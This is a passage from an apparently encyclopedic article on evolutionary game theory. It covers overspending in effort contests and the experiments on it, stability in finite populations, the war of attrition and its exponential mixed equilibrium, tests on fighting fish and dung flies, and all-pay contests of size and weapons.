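If entering the contest has a cost, players can together spend more than the prize even when r is below 1. With three players, a prize of 100 and r = 1, everyone enters in equilibrium if entry costs at most 11.1. Under Schaffer's condition, everyone enters if entry costs at most 16.7, because a player who stays out leaves the prize to the other two. At an entry cost of 16, the three players spend 100 on effort and 48 on entry. With r = 0.75, Gu and colleagues find that total spending exceeds the prize for entry costs between about 8.3 and 60.7.

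Critics doubt that people would copy a strategy that loses money. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, imagines two contests. In one, a mutant loses 1 and its rival loses 10. In the other, both players gain 2. The three players with the original strategy average −2, so the mutant can invade by Schaffer's condition. Yet the two players who gained 2 have little reason to imitate it. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, also calls such imitation implausible. If players copy only mutants that avoid a loss, each player's effort in the two-player contest with r = 1.5 stops at 50, and total spending equals the prize. The objection is weaker for animals, since an inherited strategy that loses can still spread if its rivals lose more.

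Leininger objects to the word "overdissipation", the economists' term for spending more than the prize. He argues that in nature, whatever the winner takes is no longer available to the losers, so the difference between winning and losing is nV/(n − 1), and total spending never exceeds that amount. This helps explain why players compete so hard. But it depends on treating the prize as something the losers would otherwise have shared, and the two players who each spend 75 on a prize of 100 are still worse off than if they had never competed.

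### Overspending in the laboratory

People in experiments do spend more than the equilibrium effort. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of contests with r = 1 and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess over equilibrium was 72 per cent, and in some studies participants lost money on average. In the first such experiment, Millner and Pratt (1989) had pairs compete for 8 dollars. The equilibrium effort was 2 dollars, and the average was significantly higher.

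Spite would produce an excess, but the excess should shrink as groups get larger. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues that varied the group size, and the excess grew instead:

| Players | Excess over equilibrium in the experiment | Excess if players maximise relative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 33% |
| 9 | 230% | 12.5% |

The right-hand column assumes that players compare themselves only with their own group. If they compare themselves with everyone in a larger session, the overspending predicted from spite is even smaller.

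Mistakes fit this pattern better than spite does. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize worth 120, for which the equilibrium effort is 22.5 and the spiteful effort is 30. Participants who could spend up to 60 averaged 29.3, close to the spiteful effort, but those who could spend only up to 40 averaged 21.0, although the limit still allowed them to spend 30. Someone who picks an effort at random would average 30 in the first case and 20 in the second. Sheremeta cautions that the larger budget also made participants richer, which could have affected their spending. The two studies in the review that found no significant overspending both had low spending limits relative to the prize.

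Some people also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest, Sheremeta asked participants how much they would spend to win a prize worth nothing. More than 40 per cent spent something, and those who did tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds. A player who wanted only to finish ahead of the others in money would have spent nothing. Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, suggest that differences in how much people enjoy winning may also explain the overspending in their experiment.

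Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the 30 studies and found more overspending in experiments with a single round, which they attribute to inexperience. The evidence is limited, since only seven of the 39 observations came from single-round experiments, all in the United States. Earlier analyses of the same data found no such effect.

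Spite may still play some part. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Herrmann and Orzen attributed participants' spending to spite rather than to fairness or reciprocity, and another whose results fit a combination of spite and enjoyment of winning. They also cite a later experiment in which Sheremeta tested several explanations together and found impulsivity the most important. The evidence of spite is clearer in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who expects to lose can raise the winner's price at little risk, and Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, cites experiments in which people overbid more often when they expected to lose.

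Participants also enter contests more often than equilibrium predicts. Gu and colleagues' model implies this, but overconfidence could also explain it. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that players who overestimate the effect of their own effort enter more often and can together spend more than the prize is worth. The experiments give good evidence that people don't exert equilibrium effort, but little support for rV/n as a prediction of behavior.

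### Chance and the probability of taking over

Chance also affects which strategies survive in a small population. A mutant with a lower payoff than the residents may happen to leave more offspring, and its descendants may eventually replace everyone. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, because each individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later members.

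Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, used this probability as a benchmark. In their model, one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if it meets two conditions against every mutant:

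- A single mutant has lower fitness than the residents.
- The probability that a single mutant's descendants take over is less than 1/N.

The effort rV/n meets both conditions when r = 1, because residents do better than mutants however many mutants there are. In other games, a mutant can do worse than residents while rare but better once it is common, so the second condition rules out some strategies that the first allows.

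Let f_i be the mutants' fitness and g_i the residents' when there are i mutants. If payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the probability of taking over is above 1/N when

Σ (N − i)(f_i − g_i) > 0, summed from i = 1 to N − 1

A difference in fitness matters more when there are few mutants, because it affects their chance of reaching every later stage. When stages are weighted accordingly, the average share of mutants in a large population is one third. The difference in payoffs changes linearly with the mutants' share, so selection favours a takeover if mutants would do better than residents at a share of one third. Nowak and colleagues state this as the rule that the invasion barrier must be below 1/3.

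In the Stag Hunt with a hare worth 2 and a share of a stag worth 5, the barrier against stag hunters is 0.4, so a population of hare hunters is stable by this definition too. If a share of a stag is worth 7, the barrier falls to 2/7. A lone stag hunter still catches nothing, but in any population of nine or more, its descendants take over with probability above 1/N. Hunting hare remains an ESS in the usual sense but fails the second condition.

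A mutant's chance of taking over can exceed 1/N and still be small. For a given strength of selection, the probability that a mutant replaces a strict equilibrium approaches zero as the population grows. In very small populations the two definitions differ even more. When N = 2, both of Nowak and colleagues' conditions require only that the resident earn more than the mutant when they meet, which is Schaffer's comparison. In one of their examples, a strategy that earns less than its alternative against every opponent is nevertheless the only stable one in populations of up to 17.

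The problem remains even when the mutant is very similar to the resident. With the payoff ax² + bxy from the large-population analysis, a mutant at x has an advantage of (a + εb)x² over residents at 0 when its share is ε. If a = −1 and b = 4, the mutant does worse than the residents when its share is below one quarter and better when its share is above one quarter. Since one quarter is less than one third, selection in a large finite population opposes the mutant at first but favours its takeover. A smaller x weakens both effects equally, so the result also holds for mutants arbitrarily close to the residents.

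Molina and Earn (2021) proved in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that, for every finite population size, there are cases in which selection opposes a mutant while it is rare but favours its takeover of the population. They studied a game in which players give up some of their payoff to contribute to a shared benefit. In some versions, whether selection favours a takeover depends on how differences in payoff affect births and deaths, however large the population is.

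## Waiting contests: outlasting the opponent by a moment

In a waiting contest, an animal that stays even a moment longer than its opponent always wins, whereas trying slightly harder in an effort contest only makes winning slightly more likely. For example, two birds might display at each other over a territory until one leaves. Maynard Smith analysed such contests in 1974, using a model now called the war of attrition. He intended it for displays that cause no injury and give little or no information about who would win a fight. The population is again very large.

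Each animal chooses how long it will wait, and the one that chooses the longer time wins a prize worth V. Waiting costs both animals time and energy, but only until one leaves, so the winner pays for the loser's waiting time and not for its own. With time measured in units of what it costs, an animal that waits x against an opponent that waits y earns

- V − y if x is longer than y
- −x if x is shorter than y
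- V/2 − x if the times are equal.

The ESS depends on the rule that the winner's fitness stops falling when the loser leaves. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Evolutionarily stable strategy*, there is no ESS if both contestants' fitness is reduced by their full choice, as it might be with body size.

### Why no fixed waiting time is stable

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and all residents wait 20. Each wins half its contests and earns 50 − 20 = 30. Mutants earn the following against them:

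| Mutant's waiting time | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 19 | −19 |
| 19.9 | −19.9 |
| 20.1 | 80 |
| 30 | 80 |

A mutant prepared to wait 20.1 wins every contest against residents. It never has to wait the extra 0.1, because its opponent leaves at 20. Its advantage would still be 50 if it were prepared to wait only 20.001.

A mutant that waits a moment longer does better than the residents, whatever their fixed time. If that time is above 50, the residents lose on average, so a mutant that leaves at once also does better than they do. If it is above 100, leaving at once is the best reply, because even an animal that won every contest would lose more by waiting than it gained from the prize. But if all the residents leave at once, a mutant that waits for a moment can invade. In a teaching text for the College of the Holy Cross, Kenneth Prestwich compares this cycle to the game rock–paper–scissors.

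We cannot use the derivative condition to find a stable time here. Against residents who wait 20, a mutant's payoff falls by 1 for each extra unit of time it waits below 20, jumps by a total of 100 at 20, and is flat after that. The payoff therefore has no derivative at 20, where we would need to evaluate it. In the effort contest, a small step h away from the stable effort changed a mutant's payoff by an amount proportional to h², whereas here even the smallest step above 20 raises it by V/2.

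Smoothing the jump doesn't help. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets*, describe a version by Iyer and Killingback in which the chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve with steepness α. The mutant's payoff then has a derivative, and at the residents' own waiting time it equals

αV/4 − 1/2

The residents' waiting time does not appear in this expression, so however long they wait, a slightly longer wait is an advantage if α is greater than 2/V, and a slightly shorter one is an advantage if α is smaller. No fixed time meets the condition unless α equals 2/V.

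### Deriving the random waiting time

An equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and all the waiting times that animals use must earn the same. Let p(x) be the probability density of an opponent's waiting time, and S(x) the probability that the opponent is still there at time x. An animal that has waited until x can leave or stay for another short period h. Staying costs about h. The opponent leaves during that period with probability hp(x)/S(x), and the animal then wins V. The two options are equally good if

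V p(x)/S(x) = 1

Opponents must therefore leave at the constant rate 1/V, however long the contest has lasted. This gives an exponential distribution:

S(x) = e^(−x/V) and p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V)

With V = 100, the average chosen time is 100. Half of the animals would wait no more than 69, and 5 per cent would wait longer than 300. The time an animal has already spent does not affect its decision, because it cannot get that time back and its prospects are the same as at the start.

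The expected payoff is zero, because an animal that leaves at once loses nothing and wins nothing, and every other waiting time has the same expected payoff. The average contest lasts V/2, so on average the winner gains V/2 and the loser loses V/2. The two animals' combined losses from waiting therefore average V, the full value of the prize, as does the combined effort of contestants who randomise their effort when r is above 2.

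Maynard Smith acknowledged that this may seem absurd, since a species that spent all the energy in its food on contests would starve. He answered that V is the difference between winning and losing. For an item of food, this is the energy the loser must spend to find another like it. For a territory, it is the difference in reproductive success between that territory and the next best available. The animals would still do better if they all waited only a short random time, but mutants that waited longer could invade such a population.

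### Proving that the mixture is stable

Every mutant earns 0 against the exponential mixture, as residents do, so the mixture's stability depends entirely on the tie-breaking condition. The quadratic test for this condition requires the payoff form to be negative when both of its arguments are p − q, where p is the mixture and q is any mutant strategy. In waiting contests, the prize and cost terms of this form can be treated separately.

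The prize contributes nothing. Let W(p, q) be the chance that p wins against q. One of the two animals always gets the prize, so W(p, q) + W(q, p) = 1, and each strategy wins half the time against itself. The prize part of the form is therefore V times

W(p, p) − W(p, q) − W(q, p) + W(q, q) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0

The cost to each animal is the expected length of the contest. A contest is still going on at time t if both animals are still there, which has probability S_p(t)S_q(t), and integrating this over all t gives the expected length. The cost part of the form is therefore

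−∫[S_p(t)² − 2S_p(t)S_q(t) + S_q(t)²]dt = −∫[S_p(t) − S_q(t)]²dt

If P(t) and Q(t) are the cumulative distributions, meaning the probabilities that each animal has left by time t, the whole form is

−∫[P(t) − Q(t)]²dt

This is negative unless the two distributions are identical, so the exponential mixture is an ESS. Anderson and colleagues use this calculation for a version in which the chance of winning rises continuously. The calculation works for any such curve, as long as the two animals' chances add up to 1.

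Because the mixture uses every waiting time, the Bishop–Cannings theorem implies that it is the only ESS.

Maynard Smith proved stability differently, by comparing the mixture with a mutant that always waits a fixed time m. He found that against such a mutant, a resident earns more than another mutant does by

2Ve^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m

The integral gives the same formula. The margin is V/2 when m = 0, falls to a minimum of V(ln 2 − ½), or about 0.19V, at m = V ln 2, and then rises without limit. The fixed time that does least badly is therefore the residents' median time. The integral also covers all mutants that randomise. Comparing fixed times alone does not, because a random strategy's payoff against itself also depends on how its different waiting times do against each other.

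### Selection against a slightly longer wait

A mutant that stays a moment longer gains half the prize if the residents all wait the same time, but gains nothing if they follow the exponential mixture. Suppose a mutant draws its waiting time from that mixture and then adds a short extra wait h. Against residents, its gains from winning extra contests exactly offset the extra time it spends. Against another mutant, it does worse than a resident would by about h²/(2V).

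With V = 100 and h = 1, this margin is only 0.005. If mutants make up 1 per cent of the population, their disadvantage is 0.00005 per contest. A mutant that follows an exponential distribution with a different average, μ, does worse against its own kind than a resident does by

(V − μ)²/[2(V + μ)]

For an average of 110 instead of 100, this is about 0.24. As in the Hawk–Dove game, the mutant's disadvantage shrinks with its share of the population and roughly with the square of the difference between its average and the residents' average.

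### Contests with a time limit

The payoff jump can also prevent a population from reaching its equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues consider a contest with a prize worth 1 and a time limit of 2. In equilibrium, animals leave at the usual rate until time 1.5. After that nobody leaves until the limit, because an animal that stays has an even chance of the prize and loses at most another 0.5. About 22 per cent of animals are prepared to wait until the limit.

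Anderson and colleagues followed this population under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation. Unlike the replicator equation, it allows a strategy with an above-average payoff to appear even if no animal uses that strategy yet. If animals can choose only from a finite list of times, the population always converges to equilibrium. With a continuous range of times, it did not converge from any of four starting distributions in which no animal waited exactly until the limit. The equation spreads new types over ranges of times, so it can never give a single time the 22 per cent share that equilibrium requires. Anderson and colleagues proved convergence after replacing the jump with a continuous rise in the chance of winning.

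The limit matters just as much when players choose their waiting times from a finite list. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* shows that such a contest has exactly one ESS, which always uses the longest time on the list. Even when payoffs fluctuate at random, the longest time is very unlikely to die out.

### When animals know only their own value

So far the prize has been worth the same to both animals. But a hungry animal values food more than a well-fed one, and its opponent may be unable to tell how hungry it is. Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith analysed this case in 1978. Suppose that the prize's value v to each animal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each animal knows its own value but not its opponent's. A strategy is a rule β(v) that gives a waiting time for each value.

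Animals with higher values wait longer, so as a contest continues, opponents leave in order of their values. Consider an animal with value v whose opponent is still there when all those with values below w would have left. The opponent's value must lie between w and 1. Staying until the next small group of values, of width dw, has left costs β′(w)dw and wins the prize with probability dw/(1 − w). The animal should leave when the cost equals the expected gain, and in equilibrium this must happen at w = v:

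β′(v) = v/(1 − v)

Since an animal with value 0 leaves at once, this gives

β(v) = −ln(1 − v) − v

| Value of the prize | Waiting time | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 10% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 90% | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 99% | 0.490 |

An animal that values the prize at 0.9 is prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth, but it seldom has to because most opponents leave much sooner.

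No animal randomises in this equilibrium. In *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, Metzger (2011) proves that each animal's waiting time is its only best reply, so the equilibrium is strict and therefore an ESS. Opponents with different values leave at different times, so a slightly longer wait wins only slightly more often, and the derivative condition applies again. For an animal with value 0.5, waiting 0.01 too long or too short reduces its payoff by about 0.00005.

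The two models are closely connected. Metzger cites Milgrom and Weber's result that, as the range of possible values narrows, the distribution of waiting times approaches the exponential one. Waiting times that look random to an observer may therefore reflect small differences in value that only the animal can perceive.

### When the whole population has shifted

Metzger found that the equilibrium with private values is strict, but is neither continuously stable nor a neighbourhood invader strategy. Both properties concern a population that has moved slightly away from equilibrium.

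Suppose everyone follows a slightly different rule γ, and consider an animal with value v that currently waits γ(v). If it waits a little longer, its payoff changes at the rate

(1 − v)[β′(v) − γ′(v)]/γ′(v)

The sign depends on which rule is steeper at v, not on which gives the longer waiting time. If γ is steeper than β, opponents with similar values leave further apart in time, so waiting for the next one to leave is less worthwhile.

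If γ crosses β from below at some value, animals with values just below the crossing leave earlier than β prescribes. Because γ is steeper than β there, they gain by leaving earlier still, which takes them further from equilibrium. If γ crosses from above, animals with values just below the crossing wait too long and gain by waiting even longer. So for some values, selection at first favours moving away from β, however close γ is to it.

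Metzger raises the objection that mutations happen independently, so a whole population would not switch to the same new rule at once, and agrees that such a shift seems "very odd and implausible" in most games. But with private values, the population's rule could become slightly wrong without any change in behaviour. If a small group of unusually hungry animals joins the population, the distribution of values changes, and so does the equilibrium, while everyone else still follows the old rule.

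This answer makes the shift plausible, but the damage may be limited. In Metzger's numerical example, the range of affected values narrowed as the two rules got closer. The tests also cover only the first step away from γ, so failing them does not prove that the population would never return to equilibrium. The exponential mixture passes the corresponding test, since it does better against every other strategy than that strategy does against itself. In waiting contests, the equilibrium that ties with every mutant is therefore more secure than the strict equilibrium against shifts of the whole population.

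### What the model predicts about real contests

Maynard Smith drew two predictions from the exponential mixture. Contests should vary greatly in length, and an animal should display with the same intensity however much longer it intends to stay. If an animal revealed when it would leave, and that time was shorter than V, its opponents would outlast it. Announcing a longer time would not help, because opponents could ignore the announcement and wait as usual.

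A contest ends when the first animal leaves, so researchers can observe only the shorter of the two chosen times. In *Dung Fly Struggles*, Parker and Thompson (1980) worked out how contest lengths should therefore be distributed. Both animals are still there at time x with probability e^(−2x/V), so contest lengths should also follow an exponential distribution, but with an average of V/2.

A different pattern does not refute the model if the cost of waiting changes during the contest. Norman, Taylor and Robertson (1977), in *Stable Equilibrium Strategies and Penalty Functions in a Game of Attrition*, let c(x) be the cost of waiting until time x and found the ESS

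p(x) = (1/V)c′(x)e^(−c(x)/V)

Animals should leave more often when waiting becomes more costly. Norman and colleagues timed displays by four male cowbirds in Manitoba. The display times of the three mated males clustered around a typical length, while those of a young unmated male were roughly exponential. But almost any distribution fits some cost function, so durations can test the model only if researchers measure the costs separately.

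### Siamese fighting fish

Maynard Smith found support for both predictions in Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. Vu, Iwasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and brain-transcriptomic synchronization between the two opponents*, later found that the length of fights "varied dramatically" among 17 pairs. In the eight pairs they analysed in detail, opponents bit and came up to breathe at similar rates. This similarity is weak evidence that the fish were hiding their intentions, because they could bite and breathe only when their jaws were not locked together.

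Fight lengths can vary without following an exponential distribution. In *Data of RNA-seq transcriptomes in the brain associated with aggression in males*, fights lasted 79.6 minutes on average before one fish chased the other. If their lengths were exponentially distributed, about one fight in eight would end within 10.6 minutes, the average time at which the fish in Vu and colleagues' study first locked jaws. All 17 of their pairs got as far as locking jaws, but this is only weak evidence against an exponential distribution, because all 17 fights would last that long about one time in ten even if the distribution were exponential.

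A more serious problem is that the fish respond to what happens during a contest, which an animal that had fixed its leaving time in advance would not do. Kareklas, Kunc and Arnott (2022), in *Complex strategies*, staged 120 contests, and the fish they were tracking attacked in only 36, so most relied on display. Behaviour earlier in the contest accounted for 43 per cent of the variation their models explained, and the value of the territory for 22 per cent. Fish were more likely to retreat from opponents that attacked more than they did.

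### Dung flies

Parker and Thompson carried out the most direct test. Male dung flies guard females that are mating or laying eggs on cattle droppings, and other males try to take these females. In more than nine in ten attacks, the attacker withdraws almost immediately. But if he touches the female, the two males struggle for her.

Parker and Thompson estimated, in eggs, both what a male gains by winning and what he loses by struggling. A male fertilises about 0.23 eggs per minute on average while at a dropping, so if he spends energy on struggling, he loses eggs he could have fertilised elsewhere. Parker and Thompson assumed that struggling uses between 5 and 100 times as much energy as searching. For males that struggled during mating, winning was worth between 12 and 22.5 eggs.

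They timed 69 struggles, which lasted 28.2 seconds on average. Taken together, these durations fitted an exponential distribution well. Under the model, they implied a prize worth between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs, which overlaps with the independent estimates. The fit was much less convincing when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by stage and winner:

| Stage and winner | Struggles | Average length in seconds | Exponential? |
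|---|---|---|---|
| Mating, guarding male wins | 29 | 17.0 | yes |
| Mating, attacker wins | 3 | about 120 | too few to test |
| Egg-laying, guarding male wins | 23 | 24.5 | no |
| Egg-laying, attacker wins | 14 | 37.9 | no |

The third group does fit if one struggle of more than four minutes is left out. But if the opponents were identical, each should win half the time, and the length of a struggle should not depend on who wins. The guarding males won 52 of the 69 struggles, and the struggles that attackers won usually lasted longer. Parker and Thompson concluded that the males were not playing the symmetric war of attrition, even though the combined data seemed to fit it.

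The theory gives a reason to expect this. As in the Hawk–Dove game, if animals can tell owner from intruder, the mixture is no longer an ESS, because a convention that owners stay and intruders leave at once can invade it. Such a convention would explain why many attacks end at once, but not why some males struggle. Parker and Thompson suggested that a struggle lets each male find out which is stronger. In a follow-up study, *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that the attacker in a struggle was almost always the larger male, and that the males did not seem to use fixed strategies.

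### Using duration to detect assessment

If each animal persists up to its own limit, a long contest requires two animals with high limits. Contests should therefore last longer when the loser is stronger and, to a lesser extent, when the winner is stronger. If animals compare themselves with their opponents, a stronger winner should make contests shorter, because the loser realises sooner that it is outmatched. Briffa (2014) sets out this test in *What Determines the Duration of War?* but cautions that a stronger winner can also shorten a contest by injuring its opponent.

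Zebrafish fights do not fit the simple waiting model. *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale* reports that the larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights with a clear winner. In fights that included a phase where both fish behaved alike, that phase was shorter when the larger fish was bigger, but the smaller fish's size had no significant effect. Briffa applied the same test to 44 wars between pairs of states, but found that wars lasted longer when either the winner or the loser was more powerful. This suggests that the losing side gave up when it reached its own limit rather than when it recognised that its enemy was stronger.

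## Contests of size and weapons: why no ESS exists

A waiting contest has an ESS, but a contest of size or weapons has none, because the animals commit their resources before it begins. In a waiting contest, the winner stops spending time and energy when the loser leaves. An animal that competes by growing large or heavily armed has already used all the resources that growth required, even if its opponent turns out to be tiny.

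The standard model of such contests comes from Geoff Parker and has several names. Gardiner (1980), in *The behaviour of strategy-frequencies in Parker's model*, also calls it the Scotch auction, and economists know it as the all-pay auction. Parker called it the opponent-independent costs game in *Arms races in evolution* (1983), because what an animal pays does not depend on what its opponent does. Each member of a very large population commits to a level of size or armament. The larger of two opponents wins a prize worth V without a costly fight. With size measured by what it costs to grow, an animal of size x that meets an opponent of size y earns

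- V − x if x is larger than y
- −x if x is smaller than y
- V/2 − x if the sizes are equal.

### Why no fixed size is stable

With a prize of 100, residents of a single size and two kinds of mutant earn the following against those residents:

| Residents' size | Residents | Mutant one unit larger | Mutant that invests nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 79 | 0 |
| 60 | −10 | 39 | 0 |
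| 120 | −70 | −21 | 0 |

As in a waiting contest, a slight increase wins every contest instead of half of them, so a mutant one unit larger than the residents always has a payoff 49 higher than theirs. If mutants differ only slightly from residents, the escalation never stops, even after each animal puts more into its size than the prize is worth.

Once the residents' size exceeds 50, a mutant that invests nothing also does better than they do. Against residents of size 60, its payoff is 10 higher than theirs however common it becomes, so it can replace them completely. Slightly larger mutants can then invade the unarmed population, and the escalation starts again.

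A limit on growth can stop this process. Suppose no animal can grow beyond a size of 40. Residents at the limit earn 10 each, and any smaller mutant loses every contest. A mutant of size 39, for example, earns −39. The maximum size is therefore a strict equilibrium and an ESS. If the limit is 50 or more, residents at that size earn zero or less, so animals that invest nothing do at least as well.

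### A mixture that every mutant can match

Without such a limit, any equilibrium must be mixed. No single size can have a positive probability, because a slightly larger mutant would then win all the contests that were previously ties. Let G(x) be the probability that an opponent is smaller than x. An animal of size x earns VG(x) − x, and every size in use must earn the same. The smallest animals win nothing, so they must also spend nothing, and the common payoff is zero. Hence

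G(x) = x/V

In the mixed equilibrium, sizes are spread evenly between 0 and V. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) cites a proof by Hillman and Riley that this equilibrium is unique for two contestants. *On the Efficiency of All-Pay Mechanisms* gives more general formulas for contestants who value the prize differently, and these reduce to the same even distribution when their values are equal.

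This equilibrium is not an ESS. As in the effort contest, the payoffs of two opponents always add up to V − x − y. Let p be the uniform mixture, q any mutant strategy, and p̄ and q̄ their average sizes. Two animals that use the same strategy share V − 2p̄ or V − 2q̄ equally on average. The quadratic test therefore gives

E(p, p) − E(p, q) − E(q, p) + E(q, q)

= (V/2 − p̄) − (V − p̄ − q̄) + (V/2 − q̄) = 0

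The tie-breaking condition requires residents to earn more against a mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. Any mutant that uses only sizes between 0 and V ties with the residents on the first-order condition, and by this calculation it also ties on the tie-breaking condition. If V is 100, for example, a mutant that always grows to 30 earns 0 against residents. Against that mutant, a resident wins 70 per cent of the time and spends 50 on average, which leaves it with 20. Another mutant wins half the time and spends 30, which also leaves it with 20.

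The calculation holds for any two strategies, so, as in the effort contest, only a strict equilibrium could be an ESS. Strict equilibria are pure, but every pure strategy loses to a slightly larger mutant, so this contest has no ESS. Gardiner credits the result to Rose (1978), who allowed animals to choose any size, while the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits it to Maynard Smith and Parker.

The uniform mixture is neutrally stable, so selection does not remove a mutant that becomes more common by drift. But other types can then invade. If animals of size 30 reach 10 per cent of the population, they and the residents each have an average payoff of 2, while an animal of size 31 has an average payoff of 6.9.

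### A short list of possible sizes

Gardiner allowed only finitely many levels of armament in order to study how the frequencies of different sizes change. The quadratic test still gives zero, so an ESS must be a strict equilibrium. Such an equilibrium can exist if the levels are far apart. With a prize of 100 and levels of 0, 60 and 120, staying at 0 is stable because moving to 60 loses more than the 50 it gains.

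With levels of 0, 30 and 60, no level is stable. An animal at 30 does better than the rest of a population at 0, an animal at 60 does better than the rest of a population at 30, and an animal at 0 does better than the rest of a population at 60. At the only equilibrium, 40 per cent of animals are at 0, 20 per cent at 30 and 40 per cent at 60, and all earn 20. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with any other mixture of the three levels follows a closed loop around this equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

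Waiting contests keep their single ESS even when few strategies are available, because their quadratic test is negative for every pair of strategies, as *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* proves.

### From growing to waiting by one parameter

*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* notes that the two games differ only in what the winner pays. A single number a can therefore connect them. The loser always pays its own bid in full, while the winner pays a share a of the loser's bid plus a share 1 − a of its own. The winner in effect gets back a share a of the difference between the bids. At a = 1 this is the war of attrition, a waiting contest, and at a = 0 it is the all-pay auction, a contest of size.

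Every payoff in the hybrid is a weighted average of the payoffs in the two original contests, with weights a and 1 − a. The quadratic test is then the same weighted average of the two results already found. With P and Q as the cumulative distributions of the resident's and the mutant's bids, it equals

a × (−∫[P(t) − Q(t)]²dt) + (1 − a) × 0 = −a∫[P(t) − Q(t)]²dt

This is negative for every a above zero unless the two strategies are identical, so any equilibrium of the hybrid is an ESS.

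An equilibrium does exist. If G(x) is the probability that an opponent bids less than x and g(x) is its density, a slightly higher bid gains Vg(x) in extra prizes. It costs 1 more if the animal loses but only 1 − a more if it wins, or 1 − aG(x) on average. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

g(x) = (1/V)e^(−ax/V)

for bids from 0 up to a maximum of −(V/a) ln(1 − a). As a approaches 0, the curve flattens into the uniform distribution. As a approaches 1, the maximum rises without limit and the curve becomes the exponential distribution of the waiting contest.

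The last column shows, for a prize of 100, how much more a resident earns than a mutant that always bids 50 when each meets such a mutant:

| a | Highest bid in use | Resident's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 138.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 105.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

So the ESS disappears only at a = 0, but selection in its favour is already weak when a is small. When a is 0.01 and mutants make up 1 per cent of the population, their disadvantage is about 0.0008 per contest. Chance would easily outweigh this in most real populations.

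Haigh and Rose had already studied a hybrid of the two contests in *Evolutionary game auctions* (1980), which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics cites. The derivation above needs no new stability proof because the quadratic stability test is linear in the payoffs.

Chatterjee, Reiter and Nowak (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics of biological auctions*, modelled how bids evolve in contests of waiting and of size. They drew groups of n individuals from a population and let successful bids spread. Average bids were higher in waiting contests, where the winner waits only as long as the second-highest bidder. This agrees with the two-animal equilibria, in which the average bid is V for waiting and V/2 for size. Average bids fell as more individuals took part, because each had a smaller chance of winning. Chatterjee and colleagues call the bid distributions they calculated evolutionarily stable, but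 by the definition used here, the one for two-animal contests of size is only neutrally stable in a very large population.

### Parker's repair: growth that nobody controls exactly

An animal's adult size depends on food, disease and weather as well as its genes. Parker showed in *Arms races in evolution* that this environmental variation can restore a pure ESS. In the 1983 model, a strategy sets how much an animal invests, and the investment determines a probability distribution of armament levels. A higher investment raises the average level.

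Suppose that an animal aiming for x units of extra size may end up anywhere within s units of its target, with every outcome equally likely. Growth becomes more costly as the target rises, so the animal pays x²/4, and the prize is again 100. If everyone else aims for y, a slightly higher target no longer wins every contest. It increases the chance of winning at the rate 1/(2s), which is worth 50/s per unit. The cost rises at the rate x/2. The derivative condition sets these equal at

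x* = 100/s

With s = 10, residents aim for 10, which lowers their payoff by 25 and leaves them with 25. A mutant that aims d units higher gets 0.375d² less than they do, and one that aims d units lower gets 0.125d² less. The residents' target is therefore the only best reply to itself, which makes it an ESS. A step of one tenth of a unit would have gained almost 50 if growth were exact, but here it lowers the payoff by 0.004 or less.

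The repair works only if growth varies enough:

| Variation s | Target x* | Cost | Residents' payoff | Effect of aiming one unit lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6.25 | 43.75 | loses 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 | loses 0.125 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 39.1 | 10.9 | loses 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | −50 | gains 0.25 |

When s is 5, a small advantage in size matters so much that residents invest as much as the prize is worth, and a mutant that invests nothing gets a payoff 50 higher than theirs. There is no ESS of any kind at or below the limit of s = √50 (about 7.1), because two opponents' payoffs still add up to the prize minus both costs and only a strict equilibrium could be an ESS. If sizes followed a bell-shaped curve instead, the candidate target would resist small changes at any level of variation, but mutants that invest nothing could still invade when variation was low.

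The shape of the cost function also affects whether an ESS exists. If each unit of size lowers the payoff by 1, however large the animal already is, the slope of a mutant's payoff at the residents' target is 50/s − 1, whatever that target is. When s is below 50, a mutant with a slightly higher target always does better, so the population never settles. When s is above 50, a slightly lower target is always better, and the ESS is to invest nothing. Parker likewise concluded that the ESS depends on both the variation and the cost function, and that in some cases there is none.

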